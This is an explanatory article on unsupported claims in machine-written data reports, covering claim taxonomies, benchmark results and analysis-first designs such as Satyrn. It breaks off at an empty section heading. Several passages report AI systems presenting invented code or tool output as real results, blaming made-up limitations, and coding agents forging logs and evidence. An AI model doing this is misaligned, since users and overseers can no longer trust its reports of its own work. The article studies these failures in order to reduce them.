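# Unsupported claims in automatically written data reports, and how computed evidence reduces them

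## What an automatic data report claims, and when a claim is unsupported

An automatic data report is a document, such as a quarterly sales summary or a stock-market recap, that software writes from tables or databases. A person supplies the data and a request in ordinary words, and the software returns prose, usually with many numbers and often with charts. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a test collection for this task, describes the report as an article-length text containing descriptions, analysis and conclusions, and lists Microsoft Power BI and IBM Cognos among the typical industrial applications. Some of the claims in such reports have no support in the data.

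A table holds data in rows and columns. A query is a precise instruction for retrieving or computing something from tables, and SQL is the standard language for writing queries. An aggregate is a single number that summarises many rows, such as a sum, a count or an average. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by predicting one word or word fragment at a time.

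Take a company that sells in two regions and records its sales by quarter:

| Region | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 126 | 119 | 131 |
| South | 80 | 88 | 97 | 95 |

A query that adds the two regions together for each quarter returns 200, 214, 216 and 226. These totals are computed evidence, which is output from a query, program or chart that was run on the data. Some report generators run the analysis first and give the language model these totals to write up. Others give the model only the raw table, so it produces any total in the text by predicting words.

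With eight numbers the shortcut would probably do little harm, but real tables can be far larger. In the collection that Zhang and colleagues built, 38 of the 457 tables have more than 50,000 cells. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) uses databases that average 4.6 million records. Written out as text, one of these comes to about 110 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while the long-context models the paper cites accept one or two million. At that size a program has to do the arithmetic, because no model can read the whole database.

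### From templates to agents that run code

Report generators are much older than language models. Kukich's 1983 paper *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator* describes Ana, a program that turned a day's Dow Jones quotes into the opening paragraphs of a market report. Its first module computed a list of facts from the quotes. A second applied rules to infer messages from those facts, and two more ordered the messages and expressed them in phrases taken from real stock reports. Even loose words had definitions. For example, one rule allowed "mixed" when the Dow closed up but more stocks fell than rose. For 12 January 1983, Ana reported that the average had surrendered a gain of 16.28 points. That number is not in the input, but it equals the 2:30 reading minus the previous day's close.

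The same design kept Ana's reports narrow. As Kukich noted, Ana could write that Eastman Kodak had advanced 2¾ to 85¾, but it could not add that the company had announced a new colour film, because the quotes contained nothing about film. Each new subject also needed new hand-written rules. Similar systems went into commercial use in the 1990s, first for weather forecasts.

In the 2010s researchers turned to neural networks that generate text directly from a table, after training on pairs of tables and human-written reports. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, assembled a standard test for them called RotoWire, which contains about 4,900 professionally written summaries of NBA games, each with its box score (the table of player and team statistics). To check the generated summaries, they built a program that extracted statements such as "Miami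 Heat, 95, points" and looked them up in the box score. On the test games, 99.3% of the statements extracted from the output of a simple fill-in-the-blanks template matched. For the neural models the share was between 60% and 72%, although their prose was closer to what people had written. One neural summary stated that the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets 49–49 and won "in front of their home crowd", which was false and did not appear in any record.

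The template scored near-perfectly even though every summary it produced ended with the same sentence, which said that one team would next play the Dallas Mavericks at home and the other would travel to play the Bulls, whatever the actual schedule. The box score doesn't include future games, so a check that compares extracted statistics with the box score cannot test that sentence.

Current systems are mostly agents, meaning language models that can call other programs and act on the results. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 of them. The user states a goal in plain language, and the agent fetches data, writes and runs code, draws charts and compiles the report, though few of the 45 cover every stage. *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical recent design and tests it on a database of 1.6 million conflict and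 protest events. One component generates questions, another translates each question into SQL and runs it, and later stages draft the report, compare its sentences with the sources they cite, and revise it. An ordinary program again does the arithmetic, as in Ana, but a language model now chooses what to compute and what to say about it.

### The chain from data to conclusion

To produce a claim such as "the business is growing", a reporting system queries the sales table, states the result in a sentence, and draws a conclusion from it. Errors can enter at any of these steps. Grounding a claim means tying it to the computed evidence it is based on.

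The data themselves may be wrong. If a clerk typed South's first quarter as 80 when it was really 90, a report of 13% growth follows from the table but is false, since sales grew by less than 8%. Report generators generally use the table without checking it. Liu and colleagues state that their system is meant for data that has already been cleaned, and Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues (2024) leave the user to check the raw data in *SATYRN*, which runs its analysis before any writing starts.

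The query can also measure the wrong thing, even if it runs without an error. A query that selects only the North rows returns 120 and 131, and a report built on it will put the company's growth at 9%. Query correctness means that the executed query measures what the sentence is about. *GROUND* (2026), a paper on business analytics, gives examples of incorrect queries that ran without an error on a database of vehicle repairs. When asked for the monthly number of repair orders, a language model wrote a query that counted the rows of a table with one row per line item, so an order with five items was counted five times. When a manager in the West region asked for last month's service revenue, the model left out the filters for closed orders, retail customers and active dealers, and did not restrict the query to the West.

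Two queries in one report can also define the same term differently. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of their system that keeps queries consistent, one query defined "political violence" by one column of the database and another by a different column, so the phrase covered different sets of events.

The step from query to result fails mainly when the model writes down a plausible total without running the query. Long results cause a subtler problem. Liu and colleagues note that the tables their queries return often have to be shortened before the model reads them, so they attach each column's minimum, maximum, median and mean to make up for some of the lost information.

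The sentence also has to state the query's result correctly, which is what faithfulness means here. Given sales of 200 and 226, a text that reports a rise of 26% is unfaithful, because 26 is the difference and the percentage increase is 13. Liu and colleagues took 50 numerical claims from 18 of their system's reports and checked by hand whether each was faithful and whether its query was correct. Five claims misstated the table they cited. The checkers judged none of the queries substantively wrong, though they were unsure about three. The sample is small and the system's own developers did the checking, but the result suggests that a correct query does not guarantee a correct sentence.

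The last kind of claim is the conclusion, which can be unsupported even when the figures behind it are correct. South's sales grew by 19% over the year and North's by 9%, but these figures don't show that "South will soon overtake North", especially since South's sales fell in the last quarter.

To find the step where a claim lost its support, a reader needs provenance, the record of which data, query and result the claim came from. Such records may be uncommon. Rahman and colleagues report that over 90% of the systems they surveyed lack explicit trust and safety mechanisms, a broad category in which they include making outputs auditable.

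### Supported, refuted and confabulated claims

A claim is one checkable assertion. The sentence "Sales reached 226 in Q4, the best quarter of the year" contains two claims, a value and a ranking. Sterbentz and colleagues define a claim as anything stated as true that a writer would have to look up in the data or work out from it, which excludes titles and linking phrases. They sort claims into three classes, and the sales table gives an example of each.

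The claim "Total sales rose 13% from Q1 to Q4" is supported even though no cell of the table contains the number 13. Sales totaled 200 in Q1 and 226 in Q4, and the difference of 26 is 13% of 200. Sterbentz and colleagues accept any claim that follows from the facts by an unambiguous calculation.

"Sales rose every quarter in both regions" is a refuted claim, one that the data contradict. Sales fell from 126 to 119 in North in the third quarter, and from 97 to 95 in South in the fourth. The mistake is easy to make because the company's total sales did rise every quarter, so the sentence would be supported without "in both regions".

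"The spring campaign drove South's growth" is a confabulated claim, one that the data can neither confirm nor contradict. South did grow, from 80 to 95, but the table has no column for campaigns, so no query on it could show whether there was one or what effect it had.

An unsupported claim is either refuted or confabulated, and the two types need different treatment. A correct query shows that a refuted claim is wrong and returns the right figure. No query of the existing data can do this for a confabulated claim, so someone has to find more data or delete the sentence.

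Other researchers make nearly the same distinctions under other names. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "hallucination" for generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor contradict it. In the survey's basketball example, the box score gives Houston 18 wins and 5 losses. Writing "18-4" is an intrinsic hallucination, and writing "Houston has won two straight games" is an extrinsic one.

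Theologitis and colleagues label claims as entailed, contradicted or not-enough-info, and they divide the last group into subtypes. Their examples of that group, for a database of California schools, include a claim that most families in one town choose homeschooling (the database has no such concept), a claim about what would have happened if a town had opened a new campus, and a claim that one town has the most nurturing schools. The claim about the spring campaign is the same type as the homeschooling claim.

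| Relation to the data | Sterbentz and colleagues | Theologitis and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Factual | Entailed | Faithful |
| Refuted | Refuted | Contradicted | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Confabulated | Confabulation | Not-enough-info | Extrinsic hallucination |

Some statements are harder to classify than the table suggests. Sterbentz and colleagues count opinions, recommendations and definitions that the model added from memory as confabulations. They include even correct definitions, though they grant that a definition of standard deviation might help the reader. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) instead treats a sentence calling the investment view of Home Depot "constructive" as an interpretive judgement with no single fact to check, and leaves it out of the error rate. The same report could therefore get a better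 score in one study than in the other.

The memo study also has a label, "partially verified", for doubtful cases that have no obvious place in a three-way scheme. It applied this label to one memo's claim that customer transactions were 400.4 million, up 7.6%. The figure did not exactly match the source, but the mismatch was too ambiguous to refute the claim confidently.

### Support is a relation to the data, and truth is a relation to the world

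The clerk's typing error produced a claim that was supported but false, and a claim can also be true but unsupported. Suppose the language model's training text included a statement that the company entered the South region in 2019, and the model repeats it in the report. The statement may well be true, but it is confabulated with respect to the sales table, because the table contains no evidence for or against it.

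Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found this problem in one-sentence summaries of news articles. They distinguished faithfulness, or agreement with the whole source document, from factuality, or agreement with the world. Their sense of faithfulness is wider than the one above, which concerns a sentence and the one result it cites. In one example, a model's summary correctly gave 2016 as the year of the London mayoral election, although the article did not state the year. They call such an addition a factual hallucination. The field had no consensus on whether to tolerate these additions, but they favoured allowing them if they were true and improved the summary.

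Their own measurements make that hard to rely on. Human annotators read summaries of 500 articles and found that over 90% of the material from outside the articles was wrong. Models have improved a lot since 2020, and the proportion is surely different now, but a reader who has only the source still can't tell the correct "2016" from an invented one. Ji and colleagues describe the tolerance for such additions in reports written from data as very low.

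Human writers also often make claims that can't be traced to their data. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) could trace only about 60% of the content of the human-written RotoWire summaries to the box score. In a sample of 30 games, 44% of the untraceable statements concerned past games and records, and 21% concerned the schedule. The journalists presumably knew these things or looked them up. About 6% were combined figures, such as two players' joint points, which count as supported once someone adds the numbers in the box score. The rest may be true, but a reader needs a source other than the table to check them.

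## Why a model reports trends that are not in the data

A language model can write a false sentence such as "Sales rose every quarter in both regions" for several reasons. It may have estimated the figures from the text of the table instead of calculating them, received only part of the table, or looked at the wrong column. It may have written code and then made up the output without running it. Or it may have added a trend because reports of this kind usually contain one. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, accepting longer inputs can let a model receive the whole table, but it doesn't stop the model from misreading a column.

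### Estimating instead of computing

Much of the evidence on models that write straight from a table comes from T2R-bench. For T2R-bench, Zhang and colleagues paired 457 tables with 910 report requests that GPT-4o drafted and human annotators filtered. They gave 25 models the tables as Markdown, a plain-text layout that separates columns with vertical bars. The models ran no code, so they had to estimate every total and average.

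To check the numbers, Zhang and colleagues built a numerical accuracy score, which works in five steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and picks out the groups of sentences that contain numbers.
2. A language model turns each group into a question that those numbers answer. From a sentence stating that a dealership sold 20 Accords and 116 Odysseys in July 2023, it makes the question of how many of each the dealership sold that month.
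3. Three language models specialised in programming each write Python code to find the answer in the original data file, and the code runs.
4. If at least two of the three answers agree, that answer becomes the reference. Otherwise the question drops out.
5. A language model compares the report's sentence with the reference and gives a score between 0 (complete contradiction) and 1 (complete agreement).

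The score covers only part of a report. The first step drops any claim without digits, such as "sales grew steadily". The voting instructions also discard any agreed answer of zero, so the score may miss invented sales for a month that had none. Two of the programming models can also agree on a wrong answer because both used the same wrong column.

With those limits in mind, these are the scores of six of the 25 models, out of 100:

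| Model | Single table | Several tables | Complex headers | Very large tables | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 28.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 29.4 | 53.0 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 69.4 | 60.9 | 48.0 | 28.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 54.1 | 42.3 | 27.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 54.3 | 47.6 | 26.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 12.3 | 34.1 |

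DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score, but it got only a little over half of the checkable numerical content right. Unlike GPT-4o, it writes out its reasoning before it answers, yet the two models scored about one point apart on single tables.

All of these models are old. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, and current models would very likely score higher, so the pattern across the columns probably matters more now than how high the scores are. The benchmark also didn't test the same models with the ability to run code, so the scores alone can't separate errors caused by bad arithmetic from errors with other causes.

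One of the published examples does show bad arithmetic fairly cleanly. The table has seven rows, each recording how much of a product a warehouse received and sent out, and which of two employees, Wang Jing and Li Kaihua, handled it. Qwen2.5-72B wrote a report comparing the two. It copied all fourteen quantities correctly, but most of its sums were wrong:

| | Sum of the table's rows | Figure in the report |
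|---|---|---|
| Received, Wang Jing | 101 | 91 |
| Received, Li Kaihua | 368 | 369 |
| Received, total | 469 | 460 |
| Sent out, Wang Jing | 74 | 74 |
| Sent out, Li Kaihua | 205 | 200 |
| Sent out, total | 279 | 274 |

In errors of this kind, the numbers that the model could copy are right, and the numbers that it had to calculate are slightly off. The wrong figures also agree with one another: 91 plus 369 is 460, and the report's average of 30.33 units per delivery for Wang Jing is 91 divided by three. A reader who checks only whether the report adds up will therefore miss the mistake, which can be found only by recomputing the figures from the rows.

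An error of one or two per cent can reverse a trend, because many trends are no larger than that. In the sales table of the two regions, the company's total rose from 214 in the second quarter to 216 in the third. If a model had put the third-quarter total at 212, the report would have shown a decline.

Models have become much better at writing about data. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Kasner and Dušek collected 500 new test records, such as weather data, phone specifications and ice hockey results, and had GPT-3.5 and three small open models describe them. The open models each had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Human annotators still found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the open models' texts and in 61% of GPT-3.5's.

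*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. With no special training, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.6 errors per text, ranging from 0.12 to 1.05 depending on the subject. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.4 in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models as judges, GPT-5.1 in 2026 and GPT-4 in 2024. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the current generation. Still, one error in every two short texts would add up quickly in a thousand-word report.

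### Receiving only part of a large table

The 38 largest tables in T2R-bench average 11.9 million cells, far more than any of the tested models could accept. Zhang and colleagues cut these tables to fit, and each model wrote its report from what was left. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its report on income groups around the world used "verified data from 102 countries", but the correct number is 217. Zhang and colleagues think truncation may explain the gap.

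The risk of reporting a wrong trend depends on which part of the table is cut off. If the rows run from oldest to newest and the end is missing, the report will leave out the latest months and present an old trend as the current one.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 50 faulty cases by hand. They attributed 25% of the errors to truncation, 22% to wrong numbers, 20% to content that was unrelated to the table or poorly supported by it, 17% to missing key points, and 16% to misread table structure. They chose ten cases from each table type, so very large tables are probably overrepresented in these percentages relative to the whole collection.

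A model can misreport data even when the table fits within its input limit. Kasner and Dušek shortened their weather records to under about 8,000 tokens, well within the 32,000 that their models accepted, but the forecasts still contained more than eight errors each on average. The forecasts were also the longest texts in the test and needed the most summarising, so the errors can't all be attributed to input length. Stronger models make fewer errors with the same records. Song and colleagues counted 6.1 errors per forecast for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 2.5 for the 32-billion-parameter version, and 0.8 for GPT-4.1.

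These problems don't show in the prose. Zhang and colleagues measured numerical accuracy and also had a language model rate each report's general quality, including depth of reasoning and logical coherence. DeepSeek-R1's reports scored 90.2 out of 100 for quality on single tables and 89.6 on very large tables, although their numerical accuracy fell from 74.6 to 28.4. GPT-4o's quality rating rose slightly on the very large tables. A better test is to compare the report's number of rows, number of countries or products, and first and last dates with those in the file.

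### Reporting a computation that did not happen

Giving the model a way to run code removes the need to estimate, but it doesn't force the model to use the result. A language model can't execute anything itself, so it writes code or a query, and a surrounding program called a harness runs it and pastes the output into the text before the model continues writing. If the harness never runs the code, the model can still write a passage that looks like the code's output.

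This happens with ordinary chat assistants. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites four conversations in which the assistant presented invented output as the result of running code. Users sometimes noticed these and similar fabrications, and sometimes did not comment on them.

In a small test in September 2026 for KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, the data scientist Nate Rosidi asked two versions of GPT-5.6 everyday business questions. When he asked which region performed best, one reply gave the Asia-Pacific region "$3.68M total sales (32% of all regional revenue)". The real sum is 3,675.49, in a column with no currency or unit, and the real share is 30.4%. According to the session log, the model had run no code. It had printed a code snippet and written numbers underneath it.

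In another session the model did run its queries, but what it wrote did not match the results. It wrote that Asia-Pacific sales were more than 60% above those of two American regions combined, when the gap was 2.8%. Another comparison in the same paragraph was correct. Rosidi describes only a handful of sessions, and the three files had 40, 59 and 352 rows, so the test shows that these errors still occur in recent models but is too small to estimate how often.

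Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often models report results from a tool when no tool has run. The study gave 13 somewhat older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, questions to answer using simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and retail. The models reported such results in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

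Most of this came from a flaw in the harness, which let a model write its request and its final answer together. Whenever a final answer was present, the harness accepted it and ended the session without carrying out the request, so the model had written a result without receiving one. A harness that stopped the model after each request would prevent this. The rates therefore apply to the combination of model and harness and would not carry over to a different product.

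People who see only an agent's answer have trouble spotting results it described without running any tool. Gurram compared the verdicts of three human annotators with those of a program that checked which tools had run and what they had returned. The verdicts differed on 18 runs, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. To judge the answers, the annotators had only a description of each task, not the correct values.

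A computation can also run and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then gave it a useless response. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the tool's response could not support, or if it declined to answer but blamed an invented rule or limitation. Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, nearly all because of an unsupported value.

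The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response carried an error message. It was zero with an error message, 45.3% when the response had the status "ok" but the value was blacked out, 23.3% for garbled values, and 8.1% for empty results.

The empty results matter most for data reports, because a query that finds no rows normally finishes without an error. Suppose nobody has loaded the August sales yet. A query for August returns no rows, and a model that reads this as zero will report that sales collapsed. Sethi and colleagues count reading missing data as zero among the fabrications. This behavior seems easy to change, at least in their setting. When they added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded, the dishonest share fell to 0.9%.

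The strongest recent models also make unsupported claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files and, in the same confident tone, made three claims it had not checked. One was about what a script did, another was about the design of the experiment, and the third was a whole analysis of likely criticism that assumed an unverified structure. When the user challenged the inconsistencies, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single session, which the user had reason to write up.

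Coding agents have produced many similar incidents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 in which an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as logs or data fields. Without a total number of sessions, these counts don't give an error rate.

Readers can tell whether the figures in a data report were computed by checking the log of what ran. If the log contains no execution, the model made up the numbers. Otherwise, each figure should appear in the output or follow from it by simple arithmetic. Rosidi's "60%" fails this test, even though it looked reasonable in its paragraph.

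### Using the wrong table or column

A model can copy a number accurately from the data but choose the wrong one. In one T2R-bench case, DeepSeek-R1 took a "Gross Sales" figure from the first of two tables when it needed the second. In another, the request was about the first quarter, but the model gave Shenzhen's sales as ¥4.529 million, the cumulative figure for January to May. The table had several layers of headers, with this year beside last year and single months beside running totals.

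The scores fit these examples. DeepSeek-R1's numerical accuracy fell from 74.6 on single tables to 57.6 on multiple tables and 53.4 on tables with complex headers. The text format of the table also made a difference. In Zhang and colleagues' average of numerical accuracy, coverage and general quality, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.7 with Markdown, 60.0 with HTML and 58.1 with JSON. The information was the same in each format, so part of the difficulty seems to be matching labels to numbers.

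Missing labels cause a related error. Kasner and Dušek noticed that when a record gave no units, their models filled them in. Celsius is usually a safe assumption for temperature, but wind speed could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second, and the wrong unit changes the reported speed by a factor of 3.6.

Agents that fetch data by query or tool call can go wrong in the same way, and they often fail to notice. Gurram tested this by secretly changing one detail of an agent's first request, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester when the question was about London. The agent then continued with the Manchester data. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. When the altered request ran without an error, the share rose by about 45 percentage points. The high starting rate partly reflects the harness, but the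 increase suggests that a wrong selection at the start often affects the final answer.

This error is the hardest to see from the report alone. A reader who searches the spreadsheet for 4.529 million will find it, and may conclude that the claim is correct. A check therefore has to cover the number's table, column, period and unit as well as its value.

### Adding causes and context

The errors described so far mostly produce refuted claims. Models also produce confabulated claims, especially about causes and background, and one likely reason is that the texts they learned from are full of both.

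*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) calls a human-written text divergent if it contains information that a reader could not get from the table it is paired with. Such texts are common. WikiBio is an automatically built collection that pairs about 728,000 Wikipedia fact boxes with the first sentence of the article. According to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), 62% of those sentences mention something that is not in the box. In RotoWire, the basketball collection, about 40% of the content was not in the tables.

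Training on such pairs rewards a model for writing facts that are missing from its input. The model can't learn where those facts came from, so it learns only that texts of this type contain statements of this type. Wang gives an example of invented content from a generated basketball summary, which described the Rockets trailing by eight at half-time and then outscoring the Nuggets 59–42 in the third quarter "to seal the victory on the road". The passage follows the pattern of a comeback story, but the Rockets were playing at home.

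Wang tested this explanation by removing the untraceable sentences from the training texts and retraining three existing systems, with everything else unchanged. The share of extracted statements that matched the box score rose by 2.7 percentage points on average. On the test games, it rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for one system and from 87.5% to 91.5% for another. So the untraceable sentences caused some of the errors, but clearly not all of them.

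Those systems learned only from basketball summaries, whereas a modern language model learns from a huge mixture of text that no one can fully clean in this way. The same mechanism plausibly applies, since market commentary and business reports constantly refer to events that are not in any accompanying table, but the evidence is less direct. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B extra training on about 40,000 small sets of facts, each paired with a human-written text that matched it closely. Errors fell on four of their five subjects, for example from 0.63 to 0.02 per text for ice hockey. The same training made the 1.7-billion-parameter version worse on four of the five, so training on matching texts does not help every model.

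A model seems more likely to add unsupported claims when its table is sparse. When the models Kasner and Dušek tested described an entity from a short list of facts, they made on average 1.01 claims per text that the data could not confirm or refute, and only 0.11 that the data contradicted. The facts were few and easy to copy, and the models filled the rest of the text with information from outside the data.

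Instructions can also encourage unsupported claims. The T2R-bench prompt instructs the model to write at least 1,000 words and make specific recommendations. If the data have gaps, the model is told to adjust its perspective "rather than mentioning 'insufficient data.'" Reports then score higher on quality if they reveal underlying mechanisms or causes. The warehouse table has seven rows and no column for time, effort or mistakes, yet Qwen2.5-72B concluded that Li Kaihua was the more efficient employee and recommended special training for Wang Jing.

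The same model also offered such explanations in a second report, on flush toilets in rural China. In the east, 26.0% of households had one, compared with 6.0% in the central region and 1.3% in the northeast. The report attributed the high figure in the east to the region's developed economy. Although it described economic conditions in the central region and the northeast as relatively good too, it attributed their low figures to poor construction and management of sanitary facilities. The report cited how many households owned televisions, phones and cars, but gave no figures for income, construction or management.

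Words such as "driven by", "reflects" and "due to" are worth searching for because each one introduces a causal claim that needs its own evidence. Often the table has no column that could supply that evidence. Even when it does, a correctly computed pattern may be a coincidence or have another cause.

Human checking does not reliably remove these claims. For each request, Zhang and colleagues compiled key points that a good report should contain. Language models drafted them, and annotators with experience in data analysis corrected them. One key point for the warehouse table states that Li Kaihua's inventory fell from 41 to 16, "possibly due to unrecorded outgoing activities". But each row of that table describes a different product, so the two figures count different stock and there was no decline. A report that correctly leaves out the decline loses marks for coverage.

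## Run the analysis before writing

A reporting system can compute every result before the language model starts writing. For the sales table of the two regions, a program would run the queries and give the model a list of statements, such as "Total sales in Q4 were 226" and "Total sales rose 13% from Q1 to Q4". The model then orders these statements and writes the paragraphs. It no longer has to add up columns or choose filters, and because it writes no code, it cannot make up the code's output. It can still add a cause that is not in the data or compare two of the supplied figures incorrectly.

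### From labelled data to a finished prompt

Satyrn, which Sterbentz and colleagues presented in 2024, runs the analysis before writing the report. One of its test reports ranked Oregon among the 50 US states by median wildfire size.

A person first labels the database. The labels, together called a ring, list the things that the data describe (here, wildfires and states), the properties of each, and the columns that hold them. Every property has a type, such as arithmetic, categorical or identifier, which rules out meaningless calculations. For example, a database may store a fire's ID as a whole number, which a program could average, but Satyrn won't because the ID's type is "identifier". The ring also holds readable names, units such as acres, and joins, which are instructions for matching rows in one table to rows in another.

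A user then submits a structured request that names the type of report, the subject, the measure and any filters. Each type of report has a blueprint, which is a fixed list of things to compute. For a ranking, the list contains:

- the subject's own value, its rank, and the number of competitors
- the top three
- the gap between the subject and the highest value
- the average, minimum and maximum over all competitors
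- whether the subject is above the average

For each item, Satyrn has a plan template with blanks. The template for a ranking retrieves the names and the measure, sorts by the measure, and numbers the rows. It isn't specific to fires or states, so it can also rank judges by caseload or cities by rent. Satyrn fills in the blanks from the ring, translates the plan into SQL, adds the joins, and runs the query. Satyrn doesn't use a language model up to this point.

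The results come back as numbers, so Satyrn uses templates to put them into sentences. *Analysis Augmented Report Generation*, by Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, is an earlier version of the paper. It gives the template for a rank, with blanks for the subject, the result and the measure. For Oregon, this template produced "Oregon is ranked 4 according to median fire size." Other templates produced statements that Oregon's median was 280 acres, that Alaska, Nevada and Idaho had the highest medians, and that Oregon was 689 acres below Alaska.

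The prompt combines these statements with a description of the report and writing instructions. In one published example, the instructions tell the model to use only the facts provided and to write for educated readers who may not know technical terms.

GPT-4's report on Oregon reproduced every number correctly, but it called 158.82 acres the national average when the figure is the average of the 50 state medians. It also concluded that Oregon must continue its fire prevention efforts, although the facts contained nothing about those efforts.

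A blueprint also fixes the meaning of requests that are ambiguous in ordinary language. The Satyrn test compared Satyrn with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that lets GPT-4 write and run code on uploaded files. For one report, Code Interpreter was prompted to say how far a school district was from the top of a ranking by dropout rate, and it answered "207 places away". Satyrn's ranking blueprint always computes the difference in the measure itself, here the dropout rate, so two reports can't interpret the request differently.

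### What the Satyrn test found

Sterbentz and colleagues generated 200 reports on eight subjects, including rents, wildfires, court cases and school results. Each report was a ranking, a comparison between two dates, or a comparison with a benchmark value. Two of the researchers read each report and sorted its claims by hand. The total in the paper's earlier version is 3,319 claims, or about 17 per report.

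| Setup | Model | Supported | Refuted | Confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | GPT-4 | 47.7% | 10.8% | 41.6% |
| Code Interpreter | GPT-4 | 57.0% | 33.7% | 9.3% |
| Satyrn, results as raw tables | Mistral-7B | 54.8% | 31.4% | 13.8% |
| Satyrn, results as raw tables | Mixtral-8x7B | 62.8% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Satyrn, results as raw tables | GPT-4 | 83.2% | 3.2% | 13.6% |
| Satyrn, results as sentences | Mistral-7B | 89.1% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
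| Satyrn, results as sentences | Mixtral-8x7B | 86.3% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Satyrn, results as sentences | GPT-4 | 86.3% | 1.1% | 12.6% |

With GPT-4 as the writer, changing from Code Interpreter to Satyrn cut refuted claims from 33.7% to 1.1%, but confabulated claims rose from 9.3% to 12.6%. This is consistent with Satyrn's design. It supplies correct figures, so the model is less likely to write wrong ones, but nothing prevents the model from adding other material. In a report on poverty in Lake County, Illinois, GPT-4 attributed the decline to "the county's efforts" and described an improving quality of life, though the facts it received included only poverty rates. Those facts also didn't specify which counties the comparison average covered, but GPT-4 wrote "all counties in the United States".

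For the raw-table rows, Satyrn ran the same queries but gave the model their unedited output, with column headings made of internal names and operations. GPT-4 still reached 83.2%, 26 points above Code Interpreter. Turning the tables into sentences added only 3 more points, so nearly all of GPT-4's gain came from having the right queries run. This fits the earlier version's explanation that Code Interpreter's refuted claims came from incorrect queries.

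For Mistral-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, the wording mattered far more. Its supported share rose from 54.8% to 89.1% when it received the same results as sentences instead of tables. For example, one raw-table prompt contained averages for 2010 and 2020 without stating the years, and Mistral-7B described the 2020 figure of 10.23% as the average "across all the years in question". A system that uses a small model to save money, or to keep data on its own machines, should therefore put its results into sentences before the model writes the report.

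Even when they received facts as sentences, models made mistakes when they drew comparisons that Satyrn had not computed. Mistral-7B received Lake County's 2010 poverty rate of 8.74% and the average of 12.28%, but wrongly wrote that the county was above the average and closer to the maximum of 18.03% than to the minimum of 4.63%. The blueprint for comparing two dates doesn't compute either comparison. GPT-4 placed Los Angeles in the "middle range" of rental costs after receiving the fact that it ranked 15th of 538 regions. Adding these comparisons to the blueprint would probably be an easy way to prevent such errors.

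A report can get a good supported share by claiming very little. In the first row of the table, GPT-4 had no data, yet nearly half of its claims counted as supported. It often left placeholders where the numbers should be, and many of its remaining claims were vague but true, such as that a value lay between the minimum and the maximum.

The test probably favours Satyrn, because the labellers judged claims against facts that Satyrn had produced. When another system's report disagreed with these facts, the labellers checked the data, but Satyrn's own reports were written from the same facts. The 86% therefore mainly measures how faithful Satyrn's reports are to those facts. If a ring contained a wrong join, both the report and the reference would be wrong, and the claim could count as supported.

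The statements Satyrn generates from templates can also be wrong. For Lake County, Satyrn compared the county's 24.71% fall in poverty with the 16.69% fall in the average over all counties. It then gave the model a statement that the county's change was greater than "for all other Countys", which a reader could take to mean every other county individually, though no query had tested that. In the rent data, the statements listed Glenwood Springs, Colorado, as having the highest monthly rent, at $28,465, almost six times the second-highest figure. This looks like an error in the data, but GPT-4 called it "staggering" and compared Los Angeles with it.

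The comparison with Code Interpreter is also uneven. Limits on the number and size of files restricted Code Interpreter to five of the eight subjects, so the 57% and the 86% come from different sets of reports. It often failed to produce a report, and Sterbentz and colleagues reran many prompts until it did, which if anything helped its score. Agents are much better at writing queries now than in 2024. The difference between refuted and confabulated claims is probably the most durable result, because it follows from what the design does and doesn't control.

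### Building larger findings from stored queries

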